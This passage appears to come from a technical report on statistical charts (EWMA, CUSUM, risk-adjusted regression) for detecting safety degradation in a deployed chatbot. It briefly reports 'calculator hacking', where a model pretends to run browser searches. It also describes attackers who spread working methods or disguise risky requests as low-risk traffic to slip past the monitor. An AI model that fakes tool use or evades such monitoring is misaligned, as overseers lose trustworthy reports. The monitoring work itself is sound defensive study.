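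Correlation between the metrics has to come from shared causes, because chance variation in the counts of two different behaviours is close to independent. If the counts are nearly Poisson, the metrics are only weakly correlated, and Hawkins's method adds almost nothing. It helps most when the metrics are overdispersed and move together.

It also has a weakness that follows from the rule about covariates in the previous section. If a bad update raises both metrics by 2.6 standard deviations, adjusting each metric for the other removes much of the increase, and both adjusted values are only 1.3. An update that makes a model less honest in general could well do this. And when only lying about tools gets worse, the adjusted value for fabricated facts falls to about −2, as if the model had become more truthful. The company should therefore use the adjusted charts alongside the ordinary chart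 for each metric.

Hawkins later developed a version for processes in which each step affects the ones after it. The user regresses each variable only on those that come earlier. Suppose the company counts unwanted responses before and after a safety filter that normally lets a quarter of them through. In an average week, there are 128 before the filter and 32 after it. If the filter breaks and lets half of them through, the first count stays at 128 and the second rises to 64, far above the 32 expected from the first count. If the model gets 40 percent worse, the first count rises to 179 and the second to about 45, which is what a working filter would let through. Only the first chart then raises an alarm, which indicates that the problem is in the model.

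## Choosing the alarm rule and the sample size

Limits of three standard deviations use only the current week's count. If the count is 1.9 standard deviations above expectation six weeks in a row, no week raises an alarm, although chance would almost never produce such a run. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) and a cumulative sum (CUSUM) combine evidence from successive weeks. Both detect small, lasting changes much sooner than single-week limits do, but detect large changes a little later.

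### Moving averages

Let $z_t$ be the standardized residual of week $t$, meaning its excess over the expected count in standard deviations. The EWMA is

$$A_t = w\,z_t + (1-w)\,A_{t-1}$$

If $w$ is 0.2, the latest week has 20 percent of the weight, the week before it 16 percent and the one before that 13 percent. If $w$ is 1, only the latest week counts and the EWMA becomes a single-period chart, as *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) notes. When $w$ is 0.2, the standard deviation of the EWMA is a third of that of the weekly residuals, so an upper limit of 0.95 gives about as many false alarms as a limit of 3 on single weeks.

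In the week with easier traffic and a worse system, the excess is only 1.9 standard deviations when the variance is four times the Poisson value. If the excess stays at that level, the EWMA rises from 0.38 to 0.68, 0.93 and then 1.12, and passes its limit in the fourth week.

The table below gives average delays at the baseline mix, where the expected count is 128 and the Poisson standard deviation is about 11. All three rules detect only increases, and each has a limit set to give one false alarm about every 740 weeks if the counts are normally distributed. The CUSUM is tuned to a rise of one standard deviation.

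| Lasting rise in the rate | In standard deviations | Single-week limit | EWMA ($w$ = 0.2) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1 | 44 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 18% | 2 | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 35% | 4 | 1 week | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |

Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) made the same comparison for yes-or-no hospital outcomes in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*. They set each chart to about one false alarm per 10,000 to 14,000 patients and calculated how many patients pass before the chart signals a real increase. When a complication rate doubled from 1 to 2 percent, the single-period chart took 1,000 patients, the EWMA 990 and the CUSUM 750. When the rate tripled, they took 600, 350 and 320. The CUSUM was also fastest for the large changes tested.

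The CUSUM leads partly because it was updated after every patient, as was the EWMA, while the single-period chart was updated only after each batch of 200. A chatbot company that computes its CUSUM once a week loses this advantage, but could recover some of it with daily counts. Shortening the period of a single-period chart doesn't work as well. With batches of 30 patients instead of 200, the chart detected the tripling after 150 patients instead of 600, but a false alarm came every 840 patients instead of every 14,400.

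This ranking doesn't hold in every setting. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated how well urologists follow guidelines for ordering scans and found that the EWMA gave feedback earlier than two CUSUM designs and a single-period chart. The EWMA is also easier to read because its value estimates how far the rate currently is from expectation, while a CUSUM value measures evidence of a change and is hard to interpret without knowing the formula.

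### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

To build a CUSUM, the company first chooses a target ratio $R$, the size of degradation it wants to catch. If the system is normal, the week's count has a Poisson distribution with mean $E_t$. If it has degraded by the target ratio, the mean is $R\,E_t$. The logarithm of how much better the second assumption explains the observed count $O_t$ is $O_t\log R-(R-1)E_t$, and the chart adds up these weekly steps:

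$$C_t=\max\bigl(0,\;C_{t-1}+O_t\log R-(R-1)E_t\bigr)$$

The sum rises by $\log R$ for each unwanted response observed and falls by $R-1$ for each one expected, but it never drops below zero. The chart raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit $h$.

In the week with easier traffic, the expected count is 92 among 200,000 graded responses. With a target ratio of 1.4, the average step in a normal week is −5.8, so the sum stays near zero. After the 40 percent degradation, the average step is +6.5. The 129 unwanted responses observed that week give a step of +6.6, so a chart with a limit of 6 would raise an alarm in the first week. In the week with more role play, the observed and expected counts are both 184 and the step is −11.7, so the extra role play causes no alarm.

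These steps assume Poisson variation. If the variance is four times as large, a simple correction is to divide each step by four, which makes the averages −1.5 and +1.6. With the limit set for one false alarm in about 740 weeks, the CUSUM then takes about three and a half weeks on average to detect the degradation, compared with five and a half for single-week limits. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) describes disease surveillance software that makes a more exact correction. The software fits a Poisson or negative binomial regression to the baseline, depending on the overdispersion, and computes the steps from the fitted distribution.

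The method comes from heart surgery. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) wanted to follow surgeons whose patients differed greatly in risk. They used the 6,994 British operations that Jones and Steiner later used in their study of estimation error. They fitted a logistic regression to the first two years of data, which covered 2,218 operations and 143 deaths, to predict each patient's risk of dying within 30 days. The predicted risks ranged from 2.5 to 86 percent.

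Their chart is updated after each patient instead of each week. When it is set to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient in the lowest risk group adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts 0.024. For a much sicker patient, a death adds only 0.26 and a survival subtracts 0.43. With a chatbot, an unwanted response adds practically the same amount in every stratum, because even in role play the risk is only 0.3 percent per response. Adjustment therefore works almost entirely through the expected count.

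In the surgical data, an unadjusted CUSUM signalled in early 1995 that trainee surgeons were unusually good. Their death rate was 2.5 percent, against 6.6 percent overall. Another unadjusted chart had signalled high mortality for an experienced surgeon in late 1994. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had been getting the easy cases and the experienced surgeon the hard ones. Steiner and colleagues point out that anyone acting on the unadjusted signals would have looked for causes that didn't exist.

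They also compared their steps with simply adding up observed minus expected deaths. With both charts set to one false alarm per 9,600 patients, or about one every nine years at that hospital, their chart took an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, compared with 485 for the simpler chart.

### Why the sum stops at zero

If the sum could go below zero, ten normal weeks of the easier traffic would bring it to −58. After a 40 percent degradation, it would then take nine weeks just to get back to zero.

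Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, show the problem with a popular hospital chart that adds up expected minus observed deaths and has no floor. They simulated surgeons with a normal death rate of 10 percent who each lost six patients in a row shortly before their hundredth operation. At the hundredth patient, the CUSUM was above its limit in every simulation, while the chart without a floor was outside its limits in 32 percent. When the death rate was too high from the first patient, the chart without a floor did better than the CUSUM for the first 50 patients, because there was no earlier credit to offset the excess deaths.

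Still, they suggest showing surgeons the simpler chart and letting a CUSUM in the background decide when to signal. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, similarly describe a running total of observed minus expected events as simple and intuitive for surgeons without statistical training. Pairing a simple chart with a background CUSUM seems good for a safety team too, because a manager can act on "37 more scam responses than expected".

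### Choosing the target ratio and the limit

The sum drifts upward only if the true ratio of observed to expected events is greater than $(R-1)/\log R$, where $R$ is the target ratio. This threshold is 1.19 for a target of 1.4 and 1.44 for a target of 2. If a company copied the surgeons' target of 2, its sum would therefore tend to fall after a 40 percent degradation, which is a true ratio of 1.4. With a limit of 6 and an expected count of 92 per week, the company would detect the degradation only when an unusually bad week or two pushed the sum over the limit. This would take six or seven weeks on average, compared with one or two for a target of 1.4.

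In hospitals a poor choice of target matters less. Steiner and Woodall simulated a rise in mortality from 10 to 12.5 percent, an odds ratio of about 1.3. A hundred patients later, a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the odds was above its limit in 12 percent of simulations, and one designed for the true ratio would have signalled in 15 percent. With so few deaths, both missed most of the changes. Ahmadi Nadi, Steiner and Stevens (2025), in *Risk-Adjusted learning curve assessment using comparative probability metrics*, nevertheless criticize CUSUM methods because someone has to fix performance levels in advance, often without an accepted standard. The surveillance software can avoid this by estimating the size of the change from the data as monitoring goes on. For a safety metric, though, having to specify the smallest degradation worth investigating may be useful.

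If the expected counts are right and the variation is Poisson, a limit of $h$ gives an average of at least $e^h$ weeks before a false alarm, so a limit of 6 guarantees at least 400 weeks. The true average is usually much longer (several thousand weeks in the example with an expected count of 92), so a company that wants faster detection can find a lower limit by simulation. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a CUSUM to detect when a company that hosts open-weight language models starts giving worse answers, and sets its limit at the logarithm of 100.

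A monitor can meet a target for the average time to a false alarm and still be very likely to raise one immediately. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) constructs a monitor that chooses at random between two rules before it starts. With a probability of, say, 99 percent, it raises an alarm immediately. Otherwise, it uses a limit so high that the average still meets the target. It is better to bound the chance of a false alarm within a given period. For a CUSUM with limit $h$, the chance within $m$ weeks is at most $m/e^h$, so a limit of 6.25 keeps it to at most about 10 percent for the first year.

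### A CUSUM with too little baseline

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a CUSUM on simulated medical data, so they knew exactly when something had gone wrong. The chart tracked the gap in a risk model's error rates between patients who were on Medicaid or uninsured and those with commercial insurance. They simulated three random cohorts for each of 16 diseases, which gave 48 runs of 40 windows, with 1,200 patients per window. The first eight windows served as the baseline, and from window 20 the model began to miss more of the ill patients who were on Medicaid or uninsured.

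| Alarm limit, in baseline standard deviations | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 11 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 5 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 3 |

At the middle setting, about 3,000 patients passed through the degraded model before an alarm. Roy and colleagues report an average run length of 21 windows between false alarms, which is the 576 normal windows they monitored divided by the 27 alarms. This average does not describe a typical run, because 43 of the 48 runs had no false alarm.

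The errors depended much more on the cohort than on the disease. All 27 false alarms came from one of the three cohorts, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. Roy and colleagues conclude that a limit tuned on one population doesn't carry over to another, since the cohort with the noisiest baseline had the highest limit and the most missed changes.

The design probably made this worse. The chart subtracted an allowance of 0.005 from each window's excess, which is only about a tenth of the standard deviation between windows. An average over eight windows has a standard error of about a third of a standard deviation, so in nearly four out of ten cases, chance alone would put the estimated baseline so low that the sum drifts upward even when nothing has changed. The chatbot's CUSUM tolerates much more error. With a target ratio of 1.4, the expected count can be off by up to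 19 percent before the sum starts to climb. A company with a target of 1.05 would have almost no such margin and would need a much longer baseline. The data are synthetic and there are only three cohorts, so the detection rates are weak evidence about other systems.

### Rare behaviours and the size of the sample

OpenAI measured a rate of 3.7 self-harm responses per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. If the company grades 50,000 responses a week, it can expect an average of 1.85 self-harm responses among them. The exact Poisson probabilities show that no control limit works very well with so few.

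| Alarm at | False alarm about every | Average time to catch a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 25 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 6 or more | 85 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 7 or more | 335 weeks | 12 weeks |

Because the count is a whole number, the company can't choose a threshold between these rows. An alarm at six or more seems the most reasonable, but the rate of self-harm responses could still double and stay doubled for a month and a half before anyone noticed.

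A CUSUM helps a little. Dividing its steps by $\log 2$ turns the rule for a doubling into "add the count and subtract 2.67", which can be rounded to 3 for easy arithmetic. With the alarm set at a sum of 4, a false alarm occurs about every 138 weeks and a doubling takes 5.2 weeks to detect. False alarms are rarer than with the limit of six, and detection is faster by less than a week.

Grading more responses helps far more. With 200,000 graded a week, the expected count is 7.4. Setting the alarm at a count of 15 or more then gives a false alarm about once every 109 weeks and catches a doubling in about two weeks.

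The company can also work backwards from the degradation it wants to catch. For a 90 percent chance of an alarm in the first week, with the upper limit at three standard deviations, the expected count has to be about

$$E=\left(\frac{3+1.28\sqrt{R}}{R-1}\right)^2$$

The 1.28 is the number of standard deviations that leaves a tenth of a normal distribution below it.

| Degradation to catch | Expected count needed | Responses a week at 64 per 100,000 | Responses a week at 3.7 per 100,000 |
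|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 | 36,000 | 630,000 |
| 40% | 127 | 200,000 | 3.4 million |
| 10% | 1,890 | 2.9 million | 51 million |

The required sample size is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the change to be detected. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* gives the same relation for detection time, so a fault half as large takes about four times as long to find. These sample sizes assume Poisson counts. If a shared cause moves the whole week's rate by a fifth, even 51 million responses won't be enough to detect a 10 percent degradation in one week.

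### Twenty charts

Twenty weekly charts, one for each behaviour, have 1,040 chances of a false alarm a year. The usual false alarm rate is one in 370 points, and half of those alarms are above the upper limit, so 20 charts that look only for increases produce a total of about 1.4 false alarms a year. This assumes normal data, but Mohammed (2008) points out in *Plotting basic control charts* that only artificial simulations really produce such data. Rare behaviours, for example, can cause many more false alarms. If all 20 charts gave a false alarm every 85 weeks, as the self-harm chart does, there would be about 12 a year.

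Raising the limit on each of the 20 charts to 3.8 standard deviations would give them together the false alarm rate of one chart, reducing false alarms from 1.4 a year to about one in 14 years. But the 129 unwanted responses in the week with easier traffic would then barely cross the limit. If checking an alarm takes an engineer a day, one or two false alarms a year are tolerable, so the stricter limit makes sense mainly when an alarm has serious consequences, such as withdrawing a model.

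Statisticians have also tried to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, explains that some procedures for doing this raise their thresholds as monitoring goes on. A late change may therefore take very long to detect, which is a problem for a chart meant to run for years.

*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) avoids this. Its method keeps a separate measure of evidence for each stream, which can be a CUSUM, and applies a multiple-testing rule to all the values at each moment. Evidence can start afresh at any observation, so a late change doesn't have to outweigh years of normal data. The guarantee allows more errors the longer monitoring continues, which seems realistic for a safety team that monitors indefinitely.

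### Bounding the chance of ever raising a false alarm

*Anytime-valid* methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5 percent, however long they run and whenever someone decides to look or stop. This is a stronger guarantee than a long average time to a false alarm. Xie recommends this kind of reasoning for language models because people prompt them repeatedly and use the outputs selectively.

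The regression chart can have the same guarantee without changing its steps. If the floor at zero is removed, the sum of the CUSUM steps has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $\log 20$, or 3.0, as long as the system hasn't degraded and the Poisson model is right. But the sum then builds up the credit that the floor was there to prevent. After a year of normal weeks with an expected count of 92, the sum is about −304, and a 40 percent degradation would go unnoticed for another 47 weeks.

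Published anytime-valid monitors usually test for something different from what the regression chart tests for. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the *running risk*, the average error rate since monitoring began, has risen above its original level by more than a set tolerance. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the running risk exceeds an upper bound on the original risk by more than that tolerance. The comparison doesn't adjust for the traffic mix. With a tolerance of 10 per 100,000, the extra role play would eventually cause an alarm if it lasted, because it raises the total rate from 64 to 92, but the worse system with easier traffic would never cause one, because its total rate is 64.4.

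Averaging over the whole period also means that late faults take longer to detect. Suppose the chatbot runs normally for a year and then gets 40 percent worse on the same traffic. The running average takes another 34 weeks to pass a tolerance of 10, even if we know the true rates exactly.

Zhang and colleagues' main contribution is a way to use fewer human labels. At each step, their method uses one input with a correct label and 15 more labelled by another model. It estimates the error rate from the model's labels, then corrects the estimate by the average difference between the true and model labels on the human-labelled inputs. The corrected estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the labelling model is, and a good model makes it more precise. A chatbot company could combine its grader's verdicts with a small human audit in the same way, but with only 64 unwanted responses per 100,000,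 the audit would seldom include one.

In the language-model test, a small model answered exam and common-sense questions, which became harder at step 200. The running risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a version with only the correct labels did so at about step 530. Stronger labelling models led to earlier alarms, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small Qwen model. But the monitored model stayed the same throughout, so a regression chart that adjusted for question difficulty should have raised no alarm.

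"False alarm control" can also refer to single responses. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of safe outputs that a monitor interrupts while they are still being generated. Such a monitor can stop a harmful answer partway through, which a weekly chart can't, but it doesn't test whether harmful answers have become more common.

### Letting the traffic decide when to collect labels

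If human labels are expensive, a company might want to collect more of them when the traffic looks unusual. Cao studies this approach under the strict rule that the inputs may trigger more labelling, but only the labels can justify an alarm.

In US census data, for example, a model trained in California to predict income was wrong for 17.1 percent of Californians. Cao applied it to people in Washington, DC, and in South Dakota, whose average characteristics differed from Californians' by similar amounts. The error rate fell to 14.9 percent in Washington and rose to 27.8 percent in South Dakota. An alarm based on the size of the input shift would have treated the two places alike.

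Cao's monitor compares each block of inputs with the original data. If a block looks shifted, the monitor requests every label in the next block and uses a CUSUM on those labels to decide whether to raise an alarm. In both census tasks, it found harmful shifts sooner than three monitors that scheduled their labelling from past labels alone. The best of the three took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long, and the gap was widest when labels were scarcest.

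When Cao raised the error rate without changing the inputs, the trigger could barely detect the change. In a task about commuting times with labels for 0.2 percent of cases, it failed to detect the change within 200,000 steps in all 500 runs. A monitor that used only past labels failed in two runs, and a hybrid of the two methods failed in 49. The trigger also requested many labels after harmless shifts. In Washington, where the model had become more accurate, it requested more than 99 percent of all labels.

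Cao proves that a monitor without the trigger can be delayed by a full interval between labels, because a fault may begin just after a label. If the company labels one response in 100, the delay is 99 responses, which a busy chatbot produces in seconds. Collecting enough evidence is the larger problem. By Cao's formula, distinguishing a rate of 89.6 per 100,000 from a threshold of 64 takes roughly 300,000 labelled responses at the error level used in the census tests, or 30 million responses at one label per 100. A company with a cheap grader can label that many, and the trigger would then be most useful for deciding when people should check the grader's verdicts.

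## Where the link between traffic and safety does not stay stable

Every alarm rule so far compares the observed count with an expected count, and the expected count is right only while the stable-relationship assumption holds. The assumption can fail in at least seven ways. Some cause false alarms, some hide a real degradation, and several can do either.

### The assumption in symbols

Let $Y$ be 1 if a response is unwanted and 0 if it isn't, and let $x$ stand for the covariates that the company records. In week $t$, traffic of type $x$ has the rate $\lambda_t(x)=P_t(Y=1\mid x)$. The assumption is that, unless the system degrades,

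$$\lambda_t(x)=\lambda_0(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and } t$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the baseline rate. The shares of the different types of traffic may change freely.

Statisticians make the same assumption about predictive models. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, factor the joint distribution of covariates and outcomes as $P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)$. They call a change in $P(X)$ covariate drift, which corresponds to a mix change, and a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ concept drift. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, assume that $P(Y\mid X)$ is constant during the baseline and use a hypothesis test to check whether it shifts at some unknown later time.

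But concept drift is not the same as degradation. Requests of one recorded type still differ in ways that nobody records. If $u$ stands for these unrecorded features, $\pi_t(u\mid x)$ for their shares within type $x$, and $r_t(x,u)$ for the system's rate on each kind of request, then

$$\lambda_t(x)=\sum_u \pi_t(u\mid x)\,r_t(x,u)$$

Degradation is a rise in $r$, while a change in $\pi$ is a change in the traffic mix that the covariates don't capture. The company measures only $\lambda$, so the chart can't distinguish between the two. The stable-relationship assumption therefore requires $\pi$, a property of the users, to stay the same.

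The following table has one example of each failure, with 200,000 graded responses a week and limits at three standard deviations.

| What happens | Has the system got worse? | Expected count | Observed count | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A booking tool that the baseline never included | No | 144 | 174 | False alarm in some weeks |
| Riskier requests within role play | No | 128 | 168 | False alarm |
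| A fault in 1 percent of the traffic | Yes | 128 | 134 | No alarm |
| An image tool that adds risk only in role play | Depends on the question | 128 | 188 | Alarm |
| A more permissive model that attracts new users | Yes | 184 | 208 | No alarm |
| Attackers who find a method that works | No | 128 | 152 | No alarm |
| A new model and a new customer in the same week | Unknown | 184 | 244 | Alarm |

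### Traffic that the baseline did not contain

Suppose the company adds a tool for booking travel, and 10 percent of traffic shifts from general chat to bookings. The baseline has no bookings, so the regression predicts their rate from other tool tasks, at 100 per 100,000. If the true rate is 250, the weekly count averages 174 instead of the expected 144. The upper limit is 180, so the chart gives a false alarm nearly one week in three. If bookings are instead as safe as general chat, the expected count is too high, and a 12 percent degradation would look normal. The prediction variance from the fitting stage doesn't cover this error.

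Williams and colleagues list reasons ChatGPT's traffic may change, including new applications, third-party tools, world events, seasons and privacy updates. Their replay forecasts held up fairly well across four GPT-5 models, but they warn against taking this as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

A new tool appears by name in the logs, but a new type of prompt is harder to notice because a classifier with a fixed list of types will put it into one of them. The classifier should have an "other" category, and the company should plot the share of prompts that land there or that the classifier labels with low confidence. New traffic can count toward the total rate from the first day, but it should have its own plot until there is enough data for a baseline.

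### Hidden change within a stratum

The earlier shift toward darker stories involved a quarter of role play. A much smaller shift is enough if a few requests carry most of the risk. The role-play rate of 300 might come from 90 percent ordinary requests at 100 per 100,000 and 10 percent high-risk requests at 2,100:

$$0.90\times100+0.10\times2{,}100=300$$

If the high-risk share doubles, the role-play rate rises to 500 with an unchanged model:

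$$0.80\times100+0.20\times2{,}100=500$$

The total rate rises from 64 to 84, and the weekly count is 3.5 standard deviations above expectation. This is a false alarm caused by a shift in only a tenth of role play, or one percent of all traffic. The opposite shift can hide a fault. If the high-risk share falls to 5 percent, the total rate drops to 54, and the system could then get 18 percent worse before the chart returned to its usual level.

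Concept drift often has hidden causes. Zhang, Bui and Apley give the example of models that predict whether hospital bacteria will resist an antibiotic. Replacement equipment, new staff and seasonal outbreaks can all change the resistance of new strains without being included in the covariates.

A simulation by Wu and Apley has much the same structure. They fitted a straight line to 2,000 points generated from $y=16x+5$ plus noise. The next 200 points followed the same relationship, and after that half of the points came from a second line, $y=12x+3$. In a typical run, their chart raised an alarm 58 points after the change. They count this as a correct detection of concept drift, which it is for a predictive model, because the fitted line no longer describes the data. But the first line had not moved, so a safety team that saw the same pattern would be wrong to conclude that its system had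 changed.

The flagged responses can help separate the two explanations. In a normal week, about 18 of the 60 unwanted role-play responses come from ordinary requests and 42 from high-risk ones. After the hidden mix change, the counts are 16 and 84. If a fault had instead raised every role-play rate by two thirds, they would be 30 and 70. A random sample of prompts gives a clearer answer. After the mix change, about 100 in 500 role-play prompts would be high-risk, compared with the usual 50.

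Both checks require knowing which feature matters. A team that doesn't know can train a classifier to distinguish current role-play prompts from baseline ones. If the classifier does better than guessing, the prompts have changed, and reading those it scores as most typical of the current week may suggest how. This doesn't show whether the change affects the risk.

### Faults in a small part of the traffic

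Suppose medical questions make up 1 percent of the traffic and have a rate of 300. If an update doubles that rate, the overall rate rises from 64 to 67, which adds six responses a week. The single-week limit would take about two years to detect this increase. A CUSUM with a target ratio of 1.4 would hardly ever signal, because its sum tends to grow only when the count is more than 19 percent above expected.

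A separate chart for medical questions does much better. With an expected count of 6 and an alarm at 14 or more, it gives a false alarm about every five years and detects the doubling in about three weeks. But fifty such charts would produce a false alarm every five or six weeks, so the company has to decide in advance which small strata to chart. The severity of the possible harm seems a better guide than the amount of traffic.

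Very small samples can also make a monitoring method unreliable, even if it works well on large ones. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared several tests for changes in a model's inputs over 30 days in which nothing changed. The population stability index, which compares two histograms, raised an alarm nearly every day when daily batches had fewer than 200 samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, had the best balance of false alarms and sensitivity at 200 samples. Another method raised few false alarms but also almost never detected a strong change.

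Recent work also tries to find the affected group without a list prepared in advance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) notes that performance rarely falls equally for everyone and presents a diagnostic method called SHIFT. SHIFT first tests whether any subgroup has suffered an unacceptably large decline, and then whether a shift in particular variables can explain it. Because it is meant for diagnosis, it would be more useful after an alarm or in a quarterly review than as a weekly chart.

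### Tools that change the risk of only some requests

Suppose a new image tool has no effect on the rate in general chat but triples it in role play, from 300 to 900. At first, the company offers the tool only in part of general chat. The regression has a single coefficient for the tool, and its estimate from this traffic is close to zero, so the tool appears harmless. When the company later offers the tool in half of role play, the expected rate there stays at 300 but the actual rate rises to 600. The count of 188 is 5.3 standard deviations above expectation.

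The error goes the other way if the company first tried the tool in role play. The regression then triples the expected rate wherever the tool is used. When half of general chat gets the tool, the expected total rises from 64 to 78 although the true rate hasn't changed, so a 22 percent degradation would go unnoticed.

The regression lacks an *interaction*, a coefficient that lets the tool's effect depend on the type of prompt. A table of observed and expected counts for each combination of tool and prompt type shows the problem, because the excess is in one cell rather than across the whole row. To estimate the interaction, the company needs data from that cell. The half of general chat with the tool has only about 14 unwanted responses a week, so the company would notice a tripling immediately but would need about nine weeks to detect a 40 percent increase with 90 percent probability. A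 random trial of a new tool should therefore include every major prompt type, even those that seem unlikely to be affected.

Calculator hacking, in which a model pretends to run browser searches, began with GPT-5.1 and occurs only when a certain tool is combined with a certain kind of request. Williams and colleagues forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 but measured 35.2 after release. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay setup and production. Because the rate can differ by a factor of 21 between two versions of the same environment, a fixed coefficient is a poor way to model it.

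### Users who react to the model

A chatbot's users respond to its behaviour. They learn which phrasings work, recommend the chatbot to people with similar interests, or leave. In Mandel's post office, by contrast, the amount of mail didn't depend on how well the clerks sorted it that week.

Suppose an update makes the model more willing to write violent scenes. The role-play rate rises from 300 to 360 per 100,000 responses, users hear about the change, and role play doubles to 20 percent of traffic. The total rate rises from 64 to 104. The regression attributes 28 of the 40-point increase to the traffic mix and only 12 to the system, although the update caused all of it. The weekly count is 1.8 standard deviations above expectation, so there is no alarm. A stricter update may instead lead users with high-risk requests to leave, and the lower rate among those who stay can hide a later fault.

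*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) studies a medical version of this problem, in which doctors treat the patients a model flags and so prevent the complications it predicted. A hospital could monitor only the patients who received standard care, but most of them have low predicted risks. This group also changes as doctors come to trust the model more.

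The solution is to monitor the outcome *given* the predicted risk instead of the overall error rate, just as a regression chart monitors an outcome given its covariates. Feng and colleagues prove that the hospital can then ignore the doctors' reactions if either of two conditions holds.

One is *conditional exchangeability*. Among patients with the same predicted risk, the doctor's decision to treat must be unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The other is *time-constant selection bias*, which allows the untreated patients to differ from the rest as long as the difference doesn't change over time:

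$$E[Y(0)\mid q]-E[Y\mid q,\ \text{untreated}]=h(q)$$

Here $q$ is the predicted risk and $Y(0)$ is the outcome a patient would have under standard care. The function $h$ may be large, but it must not depend on the date, so that it cancels out when the hospital compares a later period with the baseline.

The chatbot users who stay correspond to the untreated patients. Conditional exchangeability would mean that, within a stratum, the users who leave would have made requests just as risky as those of the users who stay. This is hard to believe after an update that mainly annoys one kind of user. Time-constant selection bias is a weaker assumption, requiring only that the gap between the rate for all users and the rate for remaining users stay the same. If the rate would be 340 for all users and is 300 for those who remain, a fault that adds 100 to both still appears as a rise of 100. But if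 a stricter update drives out more of the high-risk users, the gap widens and the chart shows an improvement that is partly due to their departure.

The CUSUM in the paper tracks differences between outcomes and predictions, multiplied by the covariates. With logistic regression, it is

$$C_t=\max_{t'\le t}\left\|\sum_{i=t'}^{t}(Y_i-\hat p_i)\,Z_i\right\|$$

where $Z_i$ contains the covariates of case $i$, and $\hat p_i$ is its predicted risk, estimated only from earlier cases. The maximum runs over all possible starting points of a change. Unlike the risk-adjusted CUSUM for surgeons, this chart doesn't need a target ratio. Its limits come from simulation. At each step, the software generates many sequences of outcomes for the cases that actually arrived, assuming that nothing has changed, and sets the limit so that the total chance of a false alarm follows a fixed schedule. For a chatbot,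 the limits would automatically widen in a week with more role play.

In simulations that allowed a 10 percent probability of a false alarm, the new chart detected changes more often than the other charts in most settings. Its power fell when doctors relied heavily on the model and the predictions had become wrong mainly for high-risk patients, because those patients nearly always got the treatment and so dropped out of the data. A chart that weighted patients by their chance of going untreated failed completely in that setting, even though it used the true probabilities. With a small baseline, the new chart gave too many false alarms.

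Feng and colleagues also deliberately broke the time-constancy condition by having doctors change their behaviour in a way that masked the model's decline. When the doctors changed at the same moment as the model, the chart's power fell by 30 percent. They consider this unlikely in practice, since doctors would have to know exactly when the model got worse. It seems much more likely with a chatbot, because a release can change the model's behaviour and users' reactions on the same day.

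They then applied the chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using a registry of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019, used 200 patients as the baseline, and began monitoring in mid-December 2019 with a permitted false alarm probability of 20 percent. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. By then, the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and infections had affected many patients' health. The relationship had probably changed, but the alarm couldn't show which of these causes was responsible. The analysis also assumed conditional exchangeability, which the data could not confirm.

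A second version of the model, retrained after every ten patients, raised no alarm. But its monitoring began only in October 2020, when much of the change may already have happened, so the comparison doesn't show how much the retraining helped.

Newer methods try to measure the feedback directly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes a drift detector meant to distinguish changes caused by the model from outside changes, and holdout groups, in which some patients receive standard care whatever the model predicts. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an intervention test for whether predictions alter outcomes, and a version that repeats the test at regular intervals during monitoring. A chatbot company could keep a small random group of users on the old model for a few months. If role play grew only among the other users, the new model would be the likely reason.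 Without such a group, the company could at least plot new and departing accounts by stratum to see whether its users are changing.

### Attackers who change tactics

Some people keep trying to get unwanted responses until they find a method that works. When such a method spreads, the rate of unwanted responses in a stratum can jump overnight with no change in the model. This isn't degradation by the definition used here, but the chart should still signal it. Attackers can also make a request look like a low-risk type, such as general chat, so that an unwanted response adds to the observed count there while the expected count stays low.

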